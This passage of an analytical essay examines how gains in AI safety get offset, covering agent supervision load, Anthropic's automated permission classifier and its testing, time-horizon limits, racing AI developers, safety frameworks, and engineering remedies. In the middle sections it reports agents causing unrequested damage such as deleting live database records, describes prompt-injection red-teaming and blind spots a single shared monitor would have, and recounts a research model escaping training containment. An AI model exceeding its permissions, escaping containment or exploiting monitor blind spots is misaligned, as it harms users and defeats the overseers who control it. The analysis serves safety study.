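An OpenAI employee at the 99th percentile of agent use ran agents for a combined 71 hours a day. An employee who spent a ten-hour working day only supervising could give each of those hours about eight and a half minutes. In early April, before the total rose by 88%, each hour could have received 16 minutes. The time available to supervise each hour of agent work therefore nearly halved in about two months, even if the employee was just as conscientious. The median employee ran agents for only 2.5 hours a day and could have watched all of it.

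Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) reports that a growing number of heavy users feel mentally exhausted from supervising several fast-moving agents. Woods would expect this, because people are using the improvement to work faster rather than to make their work easier.

### Why Anthropic stopped asking for approval

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check, rather than the user's approval, the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. In October Anthropic announced that it would extend the new setting to most of its other apps.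 Users can still choose manual approval.

Anthropic's main reason was that approval had become a habit. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, which alone doesn't prove carelessness, because 97% of the commands may have been safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole pieces of work, so they seem to have evaluated the plans but approved commands without much thought.

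Many users had also removed the check themselves. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. Nearly half had written standing rules to approve commands in advance, and almost all of these rules were broad enough to let through practically anything. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

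This resembles marginal creep. With each harmless command, the user sees less need for the next approval prompt, until they write a broad rule that stops the prompts. Automatic checking ignores those rules, so it added a check for these users, but it removed one for anyone who had been reading every command.

### The permission experiment

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. They then ran the classifier on the same commands.

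| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. The testers became less attentive, much like drivers using adaptive cruise control. They caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change.

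Missed dangerous commands fell about 7.8-fold, from 910 under manual approval to 116 under the automated check. If the agent attempts dangerous commands at a constant rate, its workload would have to grow more than 7.8-fold before it caused more misses than under manual approval. Anthropic reports that teams using the automated check submit about 25% more code changes. If dangerous commands also rise by 25%, the additional misses cancel less than 4% of the reduction. But if a company gives its agents four times as much work and each missed command does twice as much damage, the two increases together cancel the whole gain.

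Keeping both checks would have achieved little in this experiment, because the testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. They caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, so they did worse on the dangers that only they could have stopped. People might do better if they saw only a few important prompts a day, but the experiment didn't test that.

### How far can we trust the comparison?

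The research company recorded the testers' decisions, but Anthropic commissioned the study and published the results, and it benefits commercially if people let agents run longer. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. They also knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

Real sessions showed a smaller difference. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model judged whether the agent had done serious harm, such as deleting records from a live database, without an explicit request. It found such harm in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically checked ones. If automatic checking truly reduced harm 2.6-fold, agents doing 2.6 times as much work would cause as much harm as before. But users had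 chosen their own settings, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

Two outside firms tested the system against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to improve the classifier, and the classifier's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed.

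The other firm, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models with automatic checking on. By the 3/*n* rule, that puts the success rate below about 0.4%. However, the 720 attempts were ten repetitions of 72 scenarios, and if repetitions tend to end the same way, the bound is nearer 4%. With no permission checks, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against these models on average, so most of the protection in this test must have come from the models rather than the classifier.

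### One checker for everybody

A shared classifier makes the same mistake everywhere. Suppose agents at 1,000 companies all try to run the same new kind of dangerous command. If each company relies on a person as inattentive as the average tester, about 864 of them will approve the command and 136 will refuse it. If the companies all rely on the same classifier, it will stop either all 1,000 commands or none, depending on whether it recognises the danger.

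The worst case is only about 16% worse than relying on people, because the people were so bad at this. It matters more that we lose the 136 people who would have noticed and could have warned the others. If the classifier has a blind spot, nobody may find out until the damage is done. An attacker who finds a command that gets past the classifier can also use it against every customer.

Anthropic can fix the classifier for everyone at once, whereas nobody can make thousands of tired programmers more attentive. But a flaw in the classifier can also affect everyone at once, just as running out of fuel stops both of an airliner's engines, however good they are. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

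### The same success rate on longer tasks

People can also use up a gain in reliability by giving an agent longer tasks. METR, which tests AI models, measures their ability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

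Suppose an agent has a constant chance of ruining its work in each hour of a task. If its time horizon is *h* hours, its chance of completing a task of *t* hours is

2^(−*t*/*h*).

A user who wants an 80% chance of success can therefore choose tasks of up to

*t* = *h* × log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32*h*.

That is 19 minutes when the time horizon is one hour, and 8.7 hours when it is 27.

| | Length of task | Failures per task | Failures per 100 hours of work | Hours spent on failed tasks, per 100 |
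|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of 1 hour | 19 minutes | 20% | 62 | 20 |
| Time horizon of 27 hours, same tasks | 19 minutes | 0.8% | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Time horizon of 27 hours, longer tasks | 8.7 hours | 20% | 2.3 | 20 |

An hour of work here means the amount a skilled person would do in an hour, however quickly the agent does it. The user who moves to longer tasks still gets the full reduction in failures per hour of work, and would have to give the agent 27 times as much work, or 2,700 hours, to bring the number of failures back to 62. But the longer tasks offset all of the improvement (an offset share of 100%) when it is measured by failures per task or by the amount of work that goes into failed tasks.

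On longer tasks, an agent also does more unsupervised work after a mistake. If the user checks only the finished work, an agent that goes wrong on a 19-minute task does about ten more minutes' worth of work on average after its mistake, compared with about four and a half hours' worth on an 8.7-hour task. If it misunderstands which customer records it may delete, it has much more opportunity to delete the wrong ones on the longer task.

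The user in this example keeps the success rate fixed at 80%, but Claude Code users' success rates rose while their tasks became more valuable. This puts them somewhere between the second and third rows.

### Is the failure rate really constant?

METR's measurements don't fit a constant failure rate very well. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, gives METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. A constant failure rate would give 44 minutes at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, an early-2026 model, the figures were 14.5 hours and about one hour, where a constant rate would give 4.7 hours at 80%.

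A user who wants 80% success may therefore have to choose tasks much shorter than the 8.7 hours in the example. For a model with a 27-hour time horizon, the limit would be about five hours if it followed the same pattern as GPT-5, and about two hours if it followed that of Opus 4.6.

A user who wants 99% success has to delegate still shorter tasks, only about 23 minutes each for the 27-hour model, even with a constant failure rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that nobody has measured this limit accurately, because doing so would take many more tasks, and very short ones. METR expects the limit to grow at a similar pace to those for other success rates. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

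The time horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the estimates of human working time could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but hardly changed how fast they double. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely increases as task length goes from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Someone who had safely lengthened an agent's tasks from 5 minutes to 25 might wrongly expect the next fivefold increase to go just as smoothly.

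Work inside AI companies may be even harder. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's trend with agents' performance on real research tasks. The extrapolation gives a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, but Naam's ratios imply about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam discusses the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible.

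An agent's reliability depends on the kind of task as well as its length. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs finished models. A user who has learned to trust an agent with one kind of task can therefore cross the boundary of safe operation by giving it a different kind, even if the new task is no longer.

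### Does AI raise the pace of work?

People can work faster with a more capable agent. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that randomly assigned people to a newer or an older model and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Because everyone had the same task, the experiment measured how much time the newer model saved, but not whether an employer would let people spend the remaining time, roughly 3.6 hours, on checking.

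Workplace studies disagree about this. Johnston and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison of two products from the AI company Perplexity, in which the more autonomous one shortened tasks and led people to attempt a wider range of them, as the law of stretched systems predicts. But they also cite a field experiment in which Dillon and colleagues gave workers an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. The workers saved time, especially on email, but there was little evidence that they took on more tasks or different ones. The tool was an assistant rather than an agent, so it may have left less room for people to reorganise their work.

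Human checking may limit how much AI agents speed up software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that large gains in writing code led to smaller gains in finished software, because people later in the process remained a bottleneck. Some of those people are reviewers, and while they keep to their old standards, the extra code has to wait. Further improvements in writing code would only lengthen the queue, so a manager who wants the full benefit of the agents will be tempted to shorten the reviews.

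### More code, but how many failures?

Figures on agents' output are easier to find than figures on their failures. The 25% rise in code changes among teams with automatic checking may partly reflect which teams adopt it early. Jellyfish found that the longest, least supervised turns added about 11,800 lines of code on average, compared with about 1,000 for equally long turns under close supervision. Someone who reads 500 lines an hour would need three working days to review 11,800 lines. Jellyfish has left the effect on code quality for later research, and Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot see whether people used or discarded the code from a session.

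The share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, but this doesn't show that software now fails less often, because the total number of sessions was growing. If the total rose by more than about 74%, people spent more sessions fixing code than before. That probably happened, since the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026 alone. An increase in these sessions wouldn't show that software became less reliable either, because many of the new users would have brought old faults with them.

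A company that uses agents can answer the question for its own software by tracking outages and withdrawn changes alongside the number of changes it makes. If it makes 25% more changes, the failure rate per change has to fall by 20% to keep the total number of failures the same.

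## Do AI developers turn safety gains into speed?

An AI company that finds better ways to test, monitor and contain its models can keep its schedule and run less risk, or start on the next, more capable model sooner. Competition affects that choice because the company gets most of the benefit of moving faster, while much of the harm from an accident would fall on other people.

### Why racing companies accept more risk

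Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among making its models more capable, researching safety and serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, so a company that goes more slowly knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous stage.

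A catastrophe at any of the three companies would ruin them all, but each company causes only a third of the danger. A company that arrives early is also more likely to win a commercial prize.

Suppose the three companies are already racing and could each take one month longer. If all three did, a catastrophe would become less likely, which would raise their expected earnings by about 8.3%. The delay would cost them only 0.25%, because one of them would still win the prize. But a company that slowed down alone would achieve only a third of that reduction in risk, which is worth about 2.75% to it. It would lose 0.25% by earning its money later and 2.5% by falling behind, so it would gain nothing overall and would not wait.

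| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same companies, no prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule that binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If the prize stays but each company bears all the harm from the danger it adds, the chance of catastrophe is 33%. The race is so fast only because the prize and the companies' ability to leave some of that harm to others reinforce each other.

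These figures illustrate the argument and aren't forecasts. Gan took the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability, then adjusted the strength of the contest until that split became their best choice. If the race carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, a common rule still lowers the risk, but by 21 percentage points rather than 69.

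### What if safety research improves?

Gan also made safety research more productive and let the companies choose a new pace. The second column below gives the risk if they had kept spending half their computing power on capability.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at the old pace | New share spent on capability | Risk at the new pace | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
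| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| Doubled | 32% | 95% (the maximum) | 44% | 29% |

The companies turn part of the safety gain into speed, but total risk falls every time. Better research leaves less danger to remove, so the companies gain less safety from an extra month of learning and move faster.

Developers also speed up when safety research becomes less productive. If its productivity falls by a quarter, they devote 95% of their computing power to capability, and the risk rises to 89%. They speed up because they now learn too little from a month of research to justify waiting. So a company that speeds up after a safety improvement isn't necessarily behaving like Wilde's drivers, who take more risk because they feel safer than they need to.

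Some of this offset would happen without a race. When productivity rises by a quarter, companies under a common rule also go a little faster, and their risk falls from 5.8% to 4.9%.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of six AI and chip companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the President. Each company agreed to have internal safety controls, a team to make sure they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI.

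Gan therefore expects it not to change the speed of the race, though audits could still reduce risk by getting companies to put more effort into safety. If every company raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. By the model's equations, it would fall to about 46% if companies did not also speed up, so the offset share is about 26%.

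In this case the companies put the other 75% into capability and leave nothing for their customers. They can do that because the model doesn't include revenue from customers during the takeoff period. A real company needs that revenue, so it would probably speed up less.

A company that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule would. If one of the three adopts the slow pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals cut their capability spending only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, about a quarter as much as it would fall if all three kept to that pace. Gan finds that companies would also slow down if they all published their capability research immediately, because nobody could get ahead. However, real companies publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

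### Subsidies and rules that backfire

A government might subsidise safety to make it cheaper. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied subsidies for computing power, which a company can spend on safety or on performance. Whether cheaper computing makes AI safer depends on how much harder it is to make more capable models safe.

In their model, the odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to

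*X*^*α* / *p*^*θ*,

where *X* is the computing power spent on safety and *p* is the model's performance. Performance itself grows with the computing power spent on it, raised to the power *β*. If *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and a company doubles its spending on both, the odds change by a factor of 2^(0.5 − 0.5*θ*). When *θ* is 0.5, they improve by 19%. When *θ* is 2, they get 29% worse, although the company has spent twice as much on safety. For identical competitors, cheaper computing power reduces safety whenever *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*.

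A small subsidy to one company can also reduce safety. A very large one can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because the rivals can no longer compete and the winner can spend freely on safety. This assumes that the winner gains nothing from better performance except the prize. Even helping the company that worries more about disasters can reduce safety if its rival then neglects safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving many numerical cases and did not prove that they hold in general.

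Regulation can have a similar effect. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that creates a general AI model and a specialist that adapts it for uses such as medicine. Each pays for the safety it adds, and they share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the finished product.

In a simple version, each side earns an amount equal to the final safety score and pays the square of its contribution. Without regulation, each contributes 0.5, so the score is 1 and each makes a profit of 0.75.

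| Minimum final score for the specialist | Minimum contribution by the creator | Creator contributes | Final score | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | None | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the second row, the creator contributes nothing because the law forces the specialist to reach 0.8 anyway, so the rule makes the product less safe. When the regulator also sets a minimum for the creator, the product becomes safer and both companies earn more, because each can rely on the other to do its share.

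A strict rule for the specialist alone can also raise safety, so the danger comes from weak rules that apply only to the specialist. This model doesn't include a race, and the creator saves money rather than time. But it gives a reason to expect a developer to do less safety work when it knows its customers must make up the difference.

### Does falling behind make people less careful?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race. Participants played in pairs, and each player chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. But the more often a player chose Unsafe, the more likely they were to suffer a setback if they won or tied. A game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after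 that had a 20% chance of being the last.

The researchers set the maximum chance of a setback at 10%, 60% or 90%. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. People's scores on a separate test of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. If the opponent had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same were about 1.8 times as high. If both had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe fell by about 26% for each step they were ahead, so players who were behind were more likely to take the risk.

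The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. The effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it disappeared when the researchers excluded each player's first choice. It also seems to reverse for players who had just chosen Unsafe. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the experiment needs to be repeated before anyone relies on the result.

The failed prediction is more relevant to safety gains. Players didn't take more risks when the maximum fell from 90% to 60%, although they should have if people always offset added safety by taking more risks. They did respond to what their opponents were doing. However, they risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show how they would have treated a danger to others.

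### What the safety frameworks promise

Developers state some of their margins in safety frameworks, which describe how capable a model may become before the company needs stronger protection. In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one and be prepared to pause if those safeguards are not in place. Each threshold is a marginal boundary, so we can check whether it creeps.

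The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capability before deploying it, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. The framework does not quantify "sufficiently". A group of senior staff makes recommendations, which OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject. This version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

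The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power and every three months. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months. More untested improvements can build up in that time, but testers also have longer to do their work properly. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a broader promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace.

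OpenAI also tightened some of its limits. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg notice, that the company had begun to plan as though each new model could reach the High threshold. That adds a buffer, because the company no longer needs proof of danger before it applies safeguards.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies parts of its approach to new laws in California and the European Union. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under the European rules to reconsider its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. METR estimated in November 2026 that the time horizons of AI models double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they more than triple in six months, so a fixed interval allows more change between reviews than it did when progress was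 slower. OpenAI must also revise a report sooner if new training or new connections to other software increase the risk.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that AI developers' safety practices often don't match established methods of risk management and may even undermine them. A promise to reduce risk "sufficiently" can become weaker without anyone changing the text, whereas an airline's limit is a number of minutes from an airport, which anyone can compare with last year's.

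### OpenAI's pauses

In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the reasons were a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold while it tested smaller ones.

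The company then extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. The monitoring needed roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported that staff then had 30 minutes to confirm the alert was false or stop the work. A dangerous run could therefore continue for up to an hour after the system detected it.

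On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first of the company's models to reach the Critical threshold and that its release required stronger safeguards. On 20 September, a research model escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the emergency stop had failed. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

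During that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document a model's safety before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning. Ideally, they would write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, as other hazardous industries do. The company admitted that it would struggle to make these as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

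According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company was training its most advanced models without a live internet connection. Its system stops the work automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also reviews each model before staff start using it outside research, and again before public release. The 35 seconds don't include the time staff need to recognise a problem.

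Both pauses were costly, and they show that a leading developer can stop while its rivals continue. But both followed incidents, and Cook and Rasmussen would expect limits tightened after an accident to gradually loosen again. It is too early to tell whether OpenAI's will.

### Better safeguards or more competition?

Anthropic held back a model before any comparable incident. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was worried by how good the model had become at hacking. Those organisations used it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend.

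On 9 June, about two months later, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with added safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic thus used at least part of the safety gain to release a kind of model it had been holding back. Astra's release under stronger safeguards and OpenAI's return to training after each pause follow the same pattern.

These are the clearest signs that developers turn better safety into speed, and the frameworks are designed to work this way. A company that must wait for adequate safeguards can proceed as soon as it has them, like the airlines with more reliable engines. But nobody has a measure like the engine shutdown rate for models this capable, so we can't calculate an offset share or tell whether the public was safer with Fable 5 and its safeguards than with the restricted release.

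Competition alone seems to explain other decisions. Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise for reasons other than improved safeguards, and OpenAI's clause about rivals would let it relax its requirements even if its safeguards hadn't changed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that both companies were slowing some releases but neither was stopping. Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

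On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, the companies had found it hard to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only.

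OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe. That second point matters for measuring the safety margin, because a company that delays a release but keeps training has slowed only part of its work. It may also widen the gap between the models it is testing and the ones outsiders can examine.

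OpenAI has since asked for limits that would apply to its rivals too. On 23 November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki had proposed basing shared limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A week later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up.

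OpenAI's argument resembles Gan's. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises the company's argument that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. Under the proposal, the limits would rise as confidence in safety grows, so every developer could turn better safeguards into more capable models. OpenAI has not specified where the thresholds lie or how a company passes the first check, and both affect how much of the gain would remain as extra safety.

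## What keeps a gain in reliability from being used up?

The limits OpenAI proposed would rise as safeguards improved. They might slow the rate at which developers use up a safety gain, but they would not specify how much of it developers must keep. Other industries have tried to keep more of their gains. Some show workers where danger begins or take risky choices away from them. Others limit how many failures are allowed, loosen supervision only in stages, or make it easier for insiders and victims to object. A remedy that reduces failures per operation may not reduce total harm or the severity of the worst event, and people can weaken any of these remedies after a long safe period.

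### Showing people the boundary

Rasmussen expected people to adapt to any extra margin, so he wanted organisations to find the boundary of acceptable performance, show it to the people working near it and let them practise coping there. He doubted that safety campaigns, which work only while managers keep them up, could achieve much more in industries that were already very safe. A visible boundary might also improve efficiency, since working close to a known limit may be safer than requiring a large margin that wears away unpredictably.

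A warning lamp would have helped the driver with the new tyres described earlier. That driver liked to stay just below the first sign of trouble and so took the bend at 99 km/h, only 3 km/h below the speed at which the tyres lose their grip. If a lamp lit at 86 km/h, the same habit would keep the driver at 85, with a margin of 17 km/h. The margin was 11 km/h on the old tyres and would have been 23 on the new ones if the driver had never sped up. The lamp would therefore cut the offset share from 167% to 50%. The speed at which the engineer sets the lamp to light determines how much of the gain the driver keeps.

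The lamp reduces the risk on each trip, but it does not limit total harm if people drive more. It also works only while drivers trust it. Someone who exceeds 86 km/h a hundred times without sliding will conclude that the lamp lights too early, and may go back to driving at 99.

Practice can also lead people to use up a gain in reliability. The Canadian drivers who took curves faster after a demonstration of anti-lock brakes did so because they had learned, correctly, that the boundary of safe operation had moved outward.

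Where disasters are too rare to show where the boundary is, Rasmussen proposed checking each defence separately, since a single defence fails often enough to measure. In the earlier example of a plant with three defences, an accident became a thousand times more likely when each defence began to fail once in 10 times instead of once in 100. Engineers who test each defence 100 times a year would see about ten failures of each instead of one, and would notice the change within months. This protects against the worst event, which needs all three defences to fail. But tests interrupt production, and after several years of good results managers will probably suggest testing less often.

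Somebody also has to be told when a safety margin is being used up. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes a program that cut the computing quota of any internal service that seemed to be using less than its share. In 2021 the program received a wrong figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The system waited several weeks before applying the cut so that a person could intervene. But it alerted nobody, so those weeks went unused, and the cut caused a major outage.

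Google now searches for such conditions in advance using STAMP, a method that Leveson developed. Engineers using it treat an accident as a failure of control and work out what information each part of a system needs, and what it must do, to keep the whole safe. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that each analysis takes some weeks of engineers' time, and that the analyses have found hundreds of scenarios before they led to an outage. Nobody can say how many of them would have happened.

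### Measuring drift in software

Krasnovsky has proposed a way to measure movement toward a limit while software is running. The main example is retries. When one program calls another and the call fails, it can try again. A retry often rescues the call, but it also adds work, so engineers may limit the share of all attempts that are retries. The margin is then

margin = limit − retry share,

and any change in it has two possible sources:

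change in margin = change in limit − change in retry share.

In one of Krasnovsky's test runs, a group of services made 100 first attempts and 20 retries, so retries were 16.7% of all attempts. With a limit of 50%, the margin was 33.3 percentage points. Lowering the limit to 20% reduced the margin to 3.3 points, although the software's behavior had not changed.

The equation is more useful when the limit moves the other way. A team that raises its limit from 20% to 50% after a quiet year increases its margin by 30 points without becoming any safer. An ordinary chart of the margin would show an improvement, but Krasnovsky's method would show that all of it came from the new limit, which makes marginal creep visible. The method also records direction, so it distinguishes between two test runs that had the same retry share of 16.7%, one after falling to that level and the other after rising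 to it.

Krasnovsky tested the method on eight scripted runs of about three minutes each, in which components split, merged or replaced one another. The method had enough information to assess 304 of 362 cases, and it assessed all 304 correctly. A version that ignored the changes in components was right in only 80 cases. In a separate experiment with 250 pairs of runs, Krasnovsky looked for gradual shifts in computing power between components. Comparing the ratios between components revealed the shifts about 50 seconds earlier, on average, than comparing their plain shares, but produced nine false alarms instead of six.

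These tests show that the method can describe drift correctly in a small, controlled system. Krasnovsky has not tested whether crossing the limits makes a service fail, whether the direction of movement predicts a crossing, or whether engineers who get the warnings have fewer violations. The method also leaves out the pressures on the organisation, so it could show a team drifting without showing why.

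### Limits that people cannot trade away

People can't use up a safety gain if the design gives them no way to. Dulac and colleagues favour removing hazards altogether, such as by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one. They also recommend connectors that fit only the right socket, and interlocks, which physically prevent a dangerous combination. An interlock might cut the power when someone opens a high-voltage cabinet, so a technician in a hurry can't save time by leaving the power on.

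Backups may not preserve a gain in reliability, because they can encourage people to take risks. NASA launched Challenger in cold weather partly because each joint had a second seal, but when the first seal failed, it caused the second to fail too. Backups can also fail together. In 1983 an airliner flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the seals off an oil plug in each one.

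Unlike an interlock, a cap on use limits total harm. After a tenfold improvement in reliability, the invoice firm described earlier took on more and larger invoices, and its offset share was 156% by expected loss. If the firm had capped volume at 2,000 invoices a day and kept large invoices out of the system, the offset share would have been (2 × 1 − 1) / (10 − 1), or 11%. Keeping large invoices out would also have limited the worst single error.

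Fixed limits usually weaken through exceptions. Dulac and colleagues report that the space shuttle had over 3,000 waivers at any time for its most critical components, which numbered a little over 4,000. Each waiver allowed the shuttle to fly with a problem that engineers had not fully resolved. Someone presumably had a good reason for each one, but a limit with so many exceptions does little to restrict risk.

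Dulac and colleagues use their model of the Columbia accident, which destroyed a second shuttle in 2003, to explain why NASA could not easily protect its own safety limits. Meeting the launch schedule led people to expect more launches, while safety work caused delays. Cutting that work seemed harmless because no accident followed for some time. They suggest that an outside body could enforce the safety standards, to shield them from schedule and budget pressure.

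Outside rules can also fall behind the technology, because they take so long to write. Rasmussen estimated that American regulators needed six to ten years to write detailed safety rules, and the technology could change completely in that time. The regulators therefore came to rely on a general duty that requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to kill or seriously harm people. A general duty still applies when the technology changes, but employers can reinterpret it more easily than a numerical limit.

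Another approach is to improve safety in ways that people don't notice. Drivers do not speed up because of a beam hidden in the door, which makes a crash less severe but changes nothing about ordinary driving. An owner who studies accident records will eventually discover such a measure, however. Improvements that prevent everyday failures are harder to hide. A company may not know how its software supplier improved a product, but it will notice that errors have become rare and may then cut its checks.

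### Giving developers a budget for failures

Google deliberately uses up its spare reliability. Its software developers want to release new features quickly, while its reliability engineers want fewer changes because any release can break something. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter in the first edition of the engineering handbook *Site Reliability Engineering*, which Google has since rewritten, explains how the company uses an error budget to settle this disagreement.

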